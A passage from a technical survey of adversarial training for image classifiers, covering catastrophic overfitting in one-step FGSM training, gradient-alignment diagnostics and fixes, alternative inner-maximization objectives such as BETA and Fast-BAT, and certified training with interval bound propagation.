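In the failed runs, the network becomes moderately robust, then its accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of epochs. Stopping just before the drop preserves much of the robustness, but clean accuracy is about 15 points lower than the collapsed network's. Seven-step PGD training in the same setup reaches 50.69% accuracy under PGD, more than four points above the best one-step run, but takes 69 minutes instead of 12.

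Successful runs do produce robust networks, at least when the networks are small. Wong, Rice and Kolter trained MNIST networks with random-start FGSM and with PGD, and an exact solver verified robustness to every perturbation up to ε = 0.1 on 96.8% of test images for FGSM and 96.7% for PGD. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the collapse also occurs when training with a single step of DeepFool, another gradient-based attack.

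### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the exact worst case if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, therefore measure how much the gradient's direction varies. Their score, gradient alignment, is

the average of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ),

taken over examples and over random points η in the ball. It is 1 for a loss that is linear in the ball and about 0 if the gradients at different points are nearly perpendicular. With a single coordinate, the cosine is 1 where the slope keeps its sign and −1 where the sign flips. For the loss in the example the average works out to the worst δ, so alignment falls from 1 at θ = 0 to 0.47 at θ = 1.5.

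The same thing happens in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255, but abruptly. It collapsed around epoch 23, with these changes on the test set:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

For more than twenty epochs before the collapse, FGSM did nearly as well as PGD, and the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. FGSM then stopped working within about one epoch, even though the attack's settings stayed the same and only the model's parameters changed.

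Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, at ε = 10/255, so it does not require a large network. One of the filters had become an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise. After the collapse, this filter had kept its direction but grown much larger, while the others had not grown much. Noise too faint to affect the other filters much then switches on many of this filter's ReLU units, which changes the direction of the input gradient. Setting this one filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that caused the collapse.

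They also prove that such a network has an alignment of at least 0.5 when its weights are random and it has very many filters and image patches. For small radii, this lower bound is close to 1. This helps explain why FGSM training starts well. The initial network is nearly linear over the ball, and the attack can't fail until training makes the network less linear.

### Penalizing misaligned gradients

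If lost alignment causes the collapse, preserving it should prevent the collapse. GradAlign, the regularizer that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds

λ · (1 − gradient alignment)

to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM, because the program has to differentiate a gradient. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at the radius used in training and averaged over five runs. "Free" training computes the attack and the parameter update from the same backward pass and repeats each batch eight times.

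| Training attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Free | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevents the collapse at both radii, which is better evidence for the role of local linearity than two curves that fall together. Some runs still collapse if λ is too small. At 8/255, penalizing the length of the input gradient or the curvature of the loss also prevents the collapse, with accuracies of 46.69% and 47.25% respectively. At 16/255, the length penalty becomes unreliable and averages 13.64%, while the curvature penalty reaches 25.38%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign does better because it ignores the length of the gradient.

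The figures for 16/255 also flatter the method somewhat. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of FGSM with GradAlign from 28.88% to 20.56%.

### Attacks with a few steps

Training with two-step PGD (PGD-2) can also collapse. On CIFAR-10, it is stable at ε = 8/255, but at 16/255 its robust accuracy averages 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points across five runs, so some runs must have collapsed while others kept part of their robustness. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the results already vary this much at 12/255, where PGD-2 averages 14.30% with a standard deviation of 13 points. Adding GradAlign raises that average to 31.26%. Free training collapsed in all five CIFAR-10 runs at 16/255.

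Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with PGD-10 at any radius they tried, up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. Extra steps therefore seem to raise the radius at which collapse begins. These experiments don't show whether ten steps would be enough at every radius.

The radius at which training fails also varies with the data and the training setup. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM works up to 6/255 and random-start FGSM up to 9/255. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that random-start FGSM fails at 8/255 on the same data. On ImageNet, the order was reversed at 6/255, where plain FGSM reached 20.6% accuracy under PGD and random-start FGSM only 0.1%. The ImageNet experiment was not repeated with different random seeds because of the computation involved, so chance may have played a part.

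### Why random starts help

Wong, Rice and Kolter thought that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. Without a random start, FGSM changes each coordinate by ε, −ε or 0, so a network could learn to resist only those changes. They found some support for this when they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, because the perturbations it found tended to lie between the clean image and the edge of the ball. The worst δ in the one-coordinate example is in a similar place.

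But the perturbations don't need to be varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD-10 training with every perturbation moved to a corner of the ball, so that each component was either ε or −ε. It reached 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Robustness depends instead on which corner the attack finds, and several steps find a better one than a single step does.

They offer a different explanation, based on size. A random start followed by a step of size α and clipping gives a perturbation whose coordinates have a root-mean-square size of

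√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) ).

For the recommended α = 1.25ε, the formula gives a perturbation size of 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. The linear approximation is more accurate for smaller perturbations. At α = 2ε the formula gives the full ε, the same as plain FGSM, and this is the 16/255 step size at which training collapsed in the table from *Fast is better than free*. A test of this idea removed the randomness and shortened the FGSM step to 7/255. With early stopping, accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for the full FGSM step.

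Size cannot be the whole explanation either, because de Jorge and colleagues prevent the collapse with larger perturbations. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise η from a range twice as wide as the ball and then takes a full FGSM step without clipping the result:

δ = η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), with each coordinate of η between −2ε and 2ε.

If the gradient signs are independent of the noise, the N-FGSM perturbation has a root-mean-square size of 1.53ε per coordinate, compared with 0.89ε for random-start FGSM. Yet N-FGSM does not collapse across a wide range of radii, and it matches or beats GradAlign with about a third of the computation. N-FGSM omits clipping, which removes much of the FGSM step when the noise is large and leaves something close to random noise. De Jorge and colleagues plot the loss around images and find that it stays smooth under N-FGSM, much as under GradAlign, so strong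 noise seems to preserve local linearity indirectly.

N-FGSM's training loss is also no longer a lower bound on φ, because many of its perturbations lie outside S, where the loss can exceed φ.

*SORA* (2026) groups later variations on these ideas by strategy, including added noise and step sizes that adapt during training. One adaptive method sets the step size for each image by comparing the direction of the noise with that of the gradient.

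### Features that make the collapse more likely

Local linearity describes how FGSM fails but not why training would lead to a nonlinear network. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) looks for the reason in the data. Robust features are hard to learn, and a collapse might let the network rely on easier ones instead. The experiment adds a simple pattern to each image that depends only on the image's label and is easy to separate from the patterns for other labels. With suitable patterns, training collapses at smaller radii than on the original data. This shows that features of the data can cause a collapse. It does not establish that features already in ordinary photographs do so, because nobody can cleanly sort those into robust and non-robust ones.

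*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares the features a network uses before and after a collapse, and finds that the network almost completely loses those shared by several classes. This fits the account that the network switches to easier features, but losing the shared features could just as well be a consequence of the collapse as its cause.

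*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a hidden pattern, called a trigger, makes a network give a chosen answer. On this view, the network overfits to a trigger. Label leaking suggests that the trigger could be the FGSM perturbation, since a perturbation computed from the correct label can identify that label.

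### The weights during a collapse

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved both the current weights and a running average of past weights every 100 batches. Within one interval, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' PGD-10 accuracy stayed at 44–46% throughout.

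Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% on the paths that ended after the collapse. Pan concludes that the training loss does almost nothing to oppose the drift, and that noise from batch sampling then drives it.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. The training setup uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below 1 and so keeps the loss well above zero even for a perfect classifier. A real improvement can therefore look small as a percentage of that loss. Pan also finds that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, which eventually moves the average too, and pure noise would not do that. The one-coordinate example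 has such a direction, because every step raises θ.

Images lose robustness at different times during the collapse. In Pan's runs, about 16% of the initially robust validation images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be the images on which the network had the smallest lead for the correct class before the collapse.

### Which measurements give a warning

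A falling or level training loss gives no reason to stop training. A sudden improvement under FGSM is suspicious, though, and accuracy under FGSM above clean accuracy is a sure sign that the attack has failed. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same comparison to individual images, calling an example abnormal if the attack lowers its loss, and finds a few such examples before the collapse. Counting them requires only the loss on the clean images. In the one-coordinate example, however, the FGSM loss drops below the clean loss only at θ = 1, long after φ starts to rise at θ = 0.25.

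The most direct check is a periodic attack with several steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter run five-step PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stop if accuracy suddenly drops. This detects a collapse only after it happens, so the program must also save earlier parameters to return to. The attack must also be strong enough to reveal the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy measured with a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the radius of 8/255.

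Pan measures PGD-10 accuracy on validation images and, if it falls more than eight points below its best value, replaces the current weights with their running average. Pan tested this repair with a more elaborate one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. None of the four runs with the repair collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% of multi-step training with averaged weights. Pan calculates that with so few runs, the true collapse rate with the repair could still be as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters a great deal. In one run, raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by one epoch, and AutoAttack accuracy ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. For plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts as well, the repair yields only 38.34%.

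Alignment can give an earlier signal. Pan tracked the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found to move closely with gradient alignment. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. A check once per epoch can easily miss a window that short, so the program would have to measure alignment about every 50 batches. Gradient alignment itself needs only two input gradients per image, so frequent checks take little compute. In the one-coordinate example, FOSC at the FGSM perturbation also rises, from 0 at θ = 0 to 10 at θ = 1.

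Both kinds of check can fail. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept a validation accuracy of 59.2% under PGD-10 and a cosine of 0.854 until the end of training. On the test images, its accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and below 8% under AutoAttack.

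## Changing the inner problem so that the gradient step is justified

Closer monitoring can reveal a failed attack, but it doesn't make the outer step follow the robust loss φ. Some researchers have instead changed the inner maximization so that gradient methods can solve it or training needs no attack. In each case, either training no longer minimizes φ itself, or the proof covers only simple networks and data.

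### A penalty instead of a hard limit

A strongly concave inner problem has a single maximizer, so by Danskin's theorem the outer step is ordinary gradient descent. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, create this situation by removing the limit on the perturbation's size and penalizing its length instead:

φ_γ(θ) = max over all δ of [ g(θ, δ) − (γ/2)|δ|² ]

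Here |δ| is the Euclidean length of δ, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the input gradient of g changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upward by at most L in any direction, and the penalty adds downward curvature γ. If γ > L, the penalized loss is strongly concave, with μ = γ − L.

The loss g = θ₁ + 2δθ₂ + δ², on which a PGD attack could stop at the wrong end of the interval, has L = 2. With γ = 4, the penalized loss is θ₁ + 2δθ₂ − δ². Its only maximizer is δ = θ₂, so φ_γ = θ₁ + θ₂², which has no kink. But the penalty makes the attacker much weaker near θ₂ = 0. At θ₂ = 0.1, the penalized attacker moves δ only to 0.1, while an attacker with a hard limit of 1 moves it to 1.

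The penalized loss still says something about hard limits. For any perturbation of length at most r, the penalty is at most (γ/2)r², so

max over |δ| ≤ r of g(θ, δ) ≤ φ_γ(θ) + (γ/2)r².

This is an upper bound on the worst case, unlike the loss under an attack. In the example with r = 1, the bound is θ₁ + θ₂² + 2 and the true value is θ₁ + 2|θ₂| + 1, so the bound is too high by (1 − |θ₂|)², which is 0.81 at θ₂ = 0.1. It is exact when |θ₂| = 1, where the penalized attacker also chooses a perturbation of length 1.

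Sinha and colleagues also allow for an inexact attack. If the gap in the penalized problem is at most ν, the average squared length of ∇φ_γ over T steps is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus

2M²ν/(γ − L),

where M bounds how fast the parameter gradient changes with δ. This is the square of the earlier error bound M√(2ν/μ). Here the assumption of strong concavity holds by design, and gradient ascent reduces ν quickly, so a few more attack steps make the remaining term small.

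The guarantee requires smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid or the exponential linear unit (ELU), because no quadratic penalty can remove the upward kinks of a ReLU network. For example, if the loss is |δ|, the penalized loss |δ| − (γ/2)δ² has two maximizers, 1/γ and −1/γ, however large γ is.

The guarantee also excludes the standard ℓ∞ ball. The squared ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest coordinate, so subtracting it adds no curvature in the others, and Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic for that case. A Euclidean ball can cover the ℓ∞ ball, but for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 it needs a radius of about 1.74 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is large enough to allow a perturbation that turns a black pixel white.

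The user also cannot choose a radius for each image. The penalty corresponds to a Wasserstein constraint, which limits the average squared distance that the attacker moves the data, so the attacker may move some images further than others. The user learns that average only after training.

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained an ELU network and found the penalized loss strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Against small perturbations, the network matched or outperformed networks trained with PGD and FGSM. When they halved the penalty for more robustness, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. Against large perturbations, the method did worse than the others, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. The guarantee therefore holds for small perturbations, and Sinha and colleagues describe their method as another heuristic for larger ones.

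### Reflecting the loss in the attack

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, keep the hard limit but change the function that the attack maximizes. They consider two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and a network f whose output has the sign of the predicted label. The product z = y f(x + δ) is positive when the prediction is correct. Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy, while the attack maximizes its reflection about the origin:

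training loss: ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z))
attack loss: −ℓ(−z) = −ln(1 + e^z)

"Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks" argues that an attack should maximize a lower bound on the classification error, whereas cross-entropy is an upper bound. It gets the lower bound by reflecting the cross-entropy ℓ(z) about the origin, which gives −ℓ(−z), where z is the classification margin. With two classes, both functions fall as z rises, so the same perturbations maximize them. The reflection therefore changes neither the robust loss nor the ties between maximizers.

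Using the reflected loss changes the length of the input gradient. The gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes when the network is confident and correct, while the gradient of the reflected loss becomes small only when the network is confident and wrong. Apart from rounding, this makes no difference to the usual PGD attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient, but Mianjy and Arora analyse a version that uses the gradient itself and a Euclidean ball.

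Their first theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a fixed positive factor instead of setting them to zero. Let p(δ) be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, and suppose that some allowed perturbation δ* fools the network by a sufficient margin. Then after T attack steps of a small enough size η, PGD returns a perturbation δ̂ with

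p(δ*) ≤ 2p(δ̂) + 4ε²/(ηT).

This is a rare convergence guarantee for PGD on a nonlinear network, but the factor of 2 remains however long the attack runs. If p(δ*) is 0.6, the theorem guarantees only that p(δ̂) approaches 0.3, which is not a misclassification. If p(δ*) is 0.9999, it guarantees only a value just below 0.5. The cross-entropy loss is 9.2 at 0.9999 and about 0.69 at 0.5, so the theorem does not establish the small inner gap that the convergence proof of Jin and colleagues requires.

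The second theorem, which concerns training, assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes with every example at least a distance s from the boundary, where s is greater than ε. Every allowed perturbation then leaves the example on the correct side, at least s − ε from the boundary. One direction in parameter space therefore lowers the loss at all allowed perturbations of all examples, so gradients at different perturbations can't cancel completely.

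The proof therefore doesn't use Danskin's theorem. Its main lemma shows that training lowers the loss at the attacked inputs for any attack that stays within the ball, even a poor one. The proof uses the theorem about PGD only at the end, to show that a low loss at those inputs implies a low robust error. This error counts only examples on which an attack can produce a mistake of at least a certain margin, though for linear networks the margin can be zero. The number of updates grows like 1/(s − ε)² as the radius ε approaches s. The result holds for hidden layers of any width.

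Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that a neural network is not needed for such data. They also report that reflecting the loss does not significantly affect how trained models perform, so it mainly helps the proof.

### When cross-entropy selects the wrong perturbation

With more than two classes, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may leave the prediction correct even though another allowed perturbation changes it. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, illustrate this with two sets of class probabilities. With four classes, of which the first is correct, their example can look like this:

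| Perturbation | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.35 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so an attack that maximizes it chooses A, even though only B gives another class a higher probability and so changes the prediction. With K classes, the correct class needs a probability of at least 1/K to rank first, so a loss above ln K guarantees a mistake. A loss below ln 2, about 0.69, rules out a mistake because the correct class then has a probability above one half. Losses between these values allow either outcome. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this range is 0.69 to 2.30.

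Even an attack that finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy can fail for this reason. In a second example, the input is (x₁, x₂) = (0, −1), the three class scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the first class is correct. The attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The highest cross-entropy, 0.97, is at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the prediction is still correct. At about (0.57, −0.43), the cross-entropy is only 0.92, but the prediction is wrong because the third class has a score of 0.57 and the correct class 0.43.

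Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker maximize the margin of a wrong class j over the correct class y:

m_j(θ, δ) = score of class j at x + δ − score of class y at x + δ

The Best Targeted Attack (BETA) runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation δ* that gives a wrong class the largest margin over the correct one. If every search is exact, this margin is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists. The learner then lowers the cross-entropy at δ*. Cross-entropy is at least ln 2 (about 0.69) whenever the model misclassifies an example, so with exact searches, the average cross-entropy at δ* divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the share of examples that some allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify.

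This connects the training loss directly to robust accuracy, but the attack still has to search for a global maximum. The attack also needs more computation. On CIFAR-10, taking ten steps for each of the nine wrong classes requires 90 steps per image, compared with ten for PGD-10.

### Results and robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In the table, "best" means the parameters that did best on validation images during training, and "last" means the parameters at the end of training. All values are accuracies in percent.

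| Training | Parameters | Clean | PGD-40 | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | Best | 83.71 | 45.91 | 43.64 | 44.36 |
| PGD-10 | Last | 83.21 | 39.45 | 40.21 | 42.62 |
| BETA, 10 steps | Best | 85.37 | 45.22 | 44.54 | 44.32 |
| BETA, 10 steps | Last | 85.30 | 45.00 | 44.36 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | Best | 82.11 | 49.20 | 46.91 | 45.27 |
| BETA, 20 steps | Last | 81.72 | 48.70 | 45.90 | 45.25 |

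No single attack is strongest in every row, so the lowest figure in each row is the best estimate of robust accuracy. Between the best and last parameters, this estimate falls from 43.64% to 39.45% for PGD training and from 44.32% to 44.12% for ten-step BETA training. BETA training thus avoids most of the robust overfitting seen with PGD. At the best parameters, BETA's advantage over PGD is 0.7 points with ten steps and 1.6 points with twenty.

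Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of an unsuitable loss in the attack. Their results are consistent with this, but BETA training changes both the attack's objective and the amount of search. A PGD run with the same number of gradient steps, or one that also targeted each class separately but maximized cross-entropy, would help separate the two effects. The training results cover only one architecture on one dataset.

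BETA is nearly as strong as AutoAttack for evaluating trained models. On nine highly ranked CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time on average. A targeted version of APGD with the same number of steps matched or slightly outperformed BETA on every network. This suggests that the benefit comes from targeting each wrong class rather than from anything specific to BETA.

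### The missing term in the gradient

In ordinary adversarial training, the interaction term (∂ℓ/∂δ) · (dδ*/dθ) in the outer gradient is zero at an exact maximizer because the attacker and learner use the same loss ℓ. BETA's attacker maximizes a margin instead. A small change in its perturbation has no first-order effect on that margin but may still change the learner's cross-entropy, so the interaction term may be nonzero.

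The input gradient of cross-entropy is the sum over the wrong classes of p_j∇m_j, where p_j is the probability of class j and m_j is its margin. At a maximum of one margin inside the ball, only that class's term vanishes. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so no other terms remain and the reflected loss of Mianjy and Arora avoids the problem. The interaction term is also zero if the perturbation is at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball and every component of the margin's gradient points strictly outward, because the perturbation then stays at that corner when the parameters change slightly.

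The interaction term is substantial in the three-class example. If the third score is changed from x₁ to θx₁, with θ just above 1, the third class becomes the attacker's only best target. With the perturbation held fixed, the cross-entropy rises with θ at a rate of 0.26. But as θ grows, the best perturbation also turns toward the x₁ direction, which lowers the second class's score and reduces the loss at a rate of 0.08. The true slope is therefore about 0.17, a third less than the 0.26 the program computes. In other problems, the interaction term can be large enough to reverse the slope's sign.

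BETA training ignores this term. It finds δ*, holds it constant and takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy there, as in PGD training. BETA's training loss has a better connection to classification error, but Danskin's theorem, the usual argument for such a step, would not justify it even if the attack were exact and δ* unique.

Robey and colleagues also describe a smoothed version, which averages the cross-entropy over the best perturbation for each wrong class and gives more weight to perturbations with larger margins. Classes with equal margins get equal weight, so the update no longer depends on an arbitrary choice between them. However, the update still omits the derivative of each perturbation.

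### Computing the attack's response

*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), estimates the missing term. In bi-level optimization, one problem depends on the solution of another, and the two may have different objectives. The derivative dδ*/dθ is called the implicit gradient because only the inner problem defines δ* as a function of θ.

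In general, computing it requires the second derivatives of the attack's objective and the inverse of a very large matrix. For a ReLU network, a class margin is linear on each region, so that matrix is zero and has no inverse. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by replacing the attack with a simpler problem. Starting from a perturbation δ₀, they approximate the loss by its tangent and subtract (λ/2)|δ − δ₀|². The exact solution is one gradient step followed by projection:

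δ* = Π( δ₀ + (1/λ) ∇_δ g(θ, δ₀) )

Any coordinate that the projection clips stays at its limit when θ changes slightly, so its derivative is zero. For every other coordinate, the derivative is 1/λ times the mixed second derivative of g with respect to θ and that coordinate. The outer step then uses

∇_θ g + (1/λ) · [ sum over unclipped coordinates i of (∂²g/∂θ∂δᵢ)(∂g/∂δᵢ) ].

The formula can be checked on the loss g = θδ − δ²/2, for which φ = θ²/2. With δ₀ = 0 and λ = 2, the attack returns θ/2, halfway to the maximizer, and the ordinary outer step uses a slope of θ/2. The extra term adds θ/4, for a total of 3θ/4. The loss at the attacked input is 3θ²/8, and its exact slope is also 3θ/4, which is closer than θ/2 to φ's slope of θ.

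In general, though, the full derivative is the slope of φ − ν, so a step against it may widen the gap ν without lowering φ. Including the missing term makes the gradient correct for the chosen attack, but relating that gradient to the robust loss requires a guarantee on the gap.

The table compares this method, called Fast-BAT, with other fast training methods on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at the radius used in training.

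| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% |
| PGD-2 | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% |

Fast-BAT has the highest robust accuracy at both radii and avoids catastrophic overfitting without a penalty on gradient alignment. It takes 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 23 for random-start FGSM and 75 for GradAlign.

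These results are weak evidence that the implicit gradient helps. The full derivative would multiply the sum in the formula by 1/λ, which is about 20 at ε = 8/255. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by 0.1, so the update contains only about half a percent of the missing term. Their best version obtains δ₀ from a gradient step, although the formula treats δ₀ as independent of θ. Fast-BAT's attack also differs from the others because it uses the gradient rather than its sign. The improvement could therefore come from the attack, the small extra term, or both.

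### Minimizing a provable upper bound

Certified training replaces the maximum with a bound that the program can compute without searching. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the whole ℓ∞ ball through the network using intervals, starting with x − ε to x + ε for each pixel. In a linear layer, if input i can vary by rᵢ in either direction, an output with weights wᵢ can vary by at most the sum of |wᵢ|rᵢ in either direction. A ReLU unit then sets any negative endpoint of that output's interval to zero.

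At the last layer, subtracting the lowest possible score of the correct class from the highest possible score of wrong class j gives an upper limit u_j on that class's lead. The training loss is

φ̄(θ) = ln(1 + the sum over wrong classes of e^(u_j)) ≥ φ(θ).

The bound is an explicit function of the parameters, so software can differentiate it directly. It still has kinks, for example where a weight is zero, but training on it doesn't require an attack to get close to a maximum or choose among tied perturbations. If φ̄ is below 0.69 for an example, the network provably classifies that example correctly under every allowed perturbation.

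The drawback is that φ̄ may be far above φ. Suppose a wrong class leads the correct class by ReLU(δ) + ReLU(−δ), with δ between −1 and 1. This sum equals |δ|, so it never exceeds 1, and the robust loss with two classes is 1.31. IBP bounds each unit by 1 and adds the bounds to get 2, because the intervals do not record that the two units are never active together. The resulting bound on the loss is 2.13. Such errors can grow from layer to layer, and training has to restrict the network to keep them small, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

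Training with tighter bounds has usually produced worse networks. As with the attacks, solving the inner problem more accurately does not always produce a better model. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes the success of the loosest bounds to their relative smoothness and continuity.

The leading recent methods therefore combine IBP with PGD attacks. One form of combined loss is

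(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · φ̄, with α between 0 and 1.

The first part is at most φ and the second is at least φ, so their average may be above or below φ. In the example above, if the attack stops at δ = 0.85, its loss is 1.21. With α = 0.1, the combined loss is 1.30, slightly below the robust loss of 1.31. A low combined loss therefore doesn't certify robustness during training, and a separate verifier has to check the finished network. The gradient of the first part also depends on the perturbation that the attack finds, so ties and inexact attacks are again a problem for that part.

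Adversarially trained networks usually resist attacks well, but verifiers cannot prove their robustness in a reasonable time. The IBP term makes such proofs easier, and the attack term preserves more accuracy. De Palma reports that certified networks are still much less accurate on clean inputs and less robust to attacks than adversarially trained ones.

The difference can be large, as two older CIFAR-10 networks show. The certified network that Tjeng and colleagues examined has a clean accuracy of about 27% and a robust accuracy proven to be at least 22%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87% and a robust accuracy of at most 44%. Later certified methods have improved on these results.

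Comparisons among certified methods also depend on the verifier. A verifier that uses only approximate bounds may fail to certify an image that a complete search could certify. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) retrained four methods on CIFAR-10. For one of them, it had to compare results from approximate verification with published results from complete verification.

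Two recent methods use an adversarially trained network as a teacher to narrow the gap. De Palma trains the certified network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's internal features, and finds that the student has much higher certified robustness than the teacher. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead train the student to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, and add the IBP loss. Under the same conditions, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over matching features. The teacher's probabilities replace the fixed label in the attack term, so that term is no longer a lower bound on the original robust loss.
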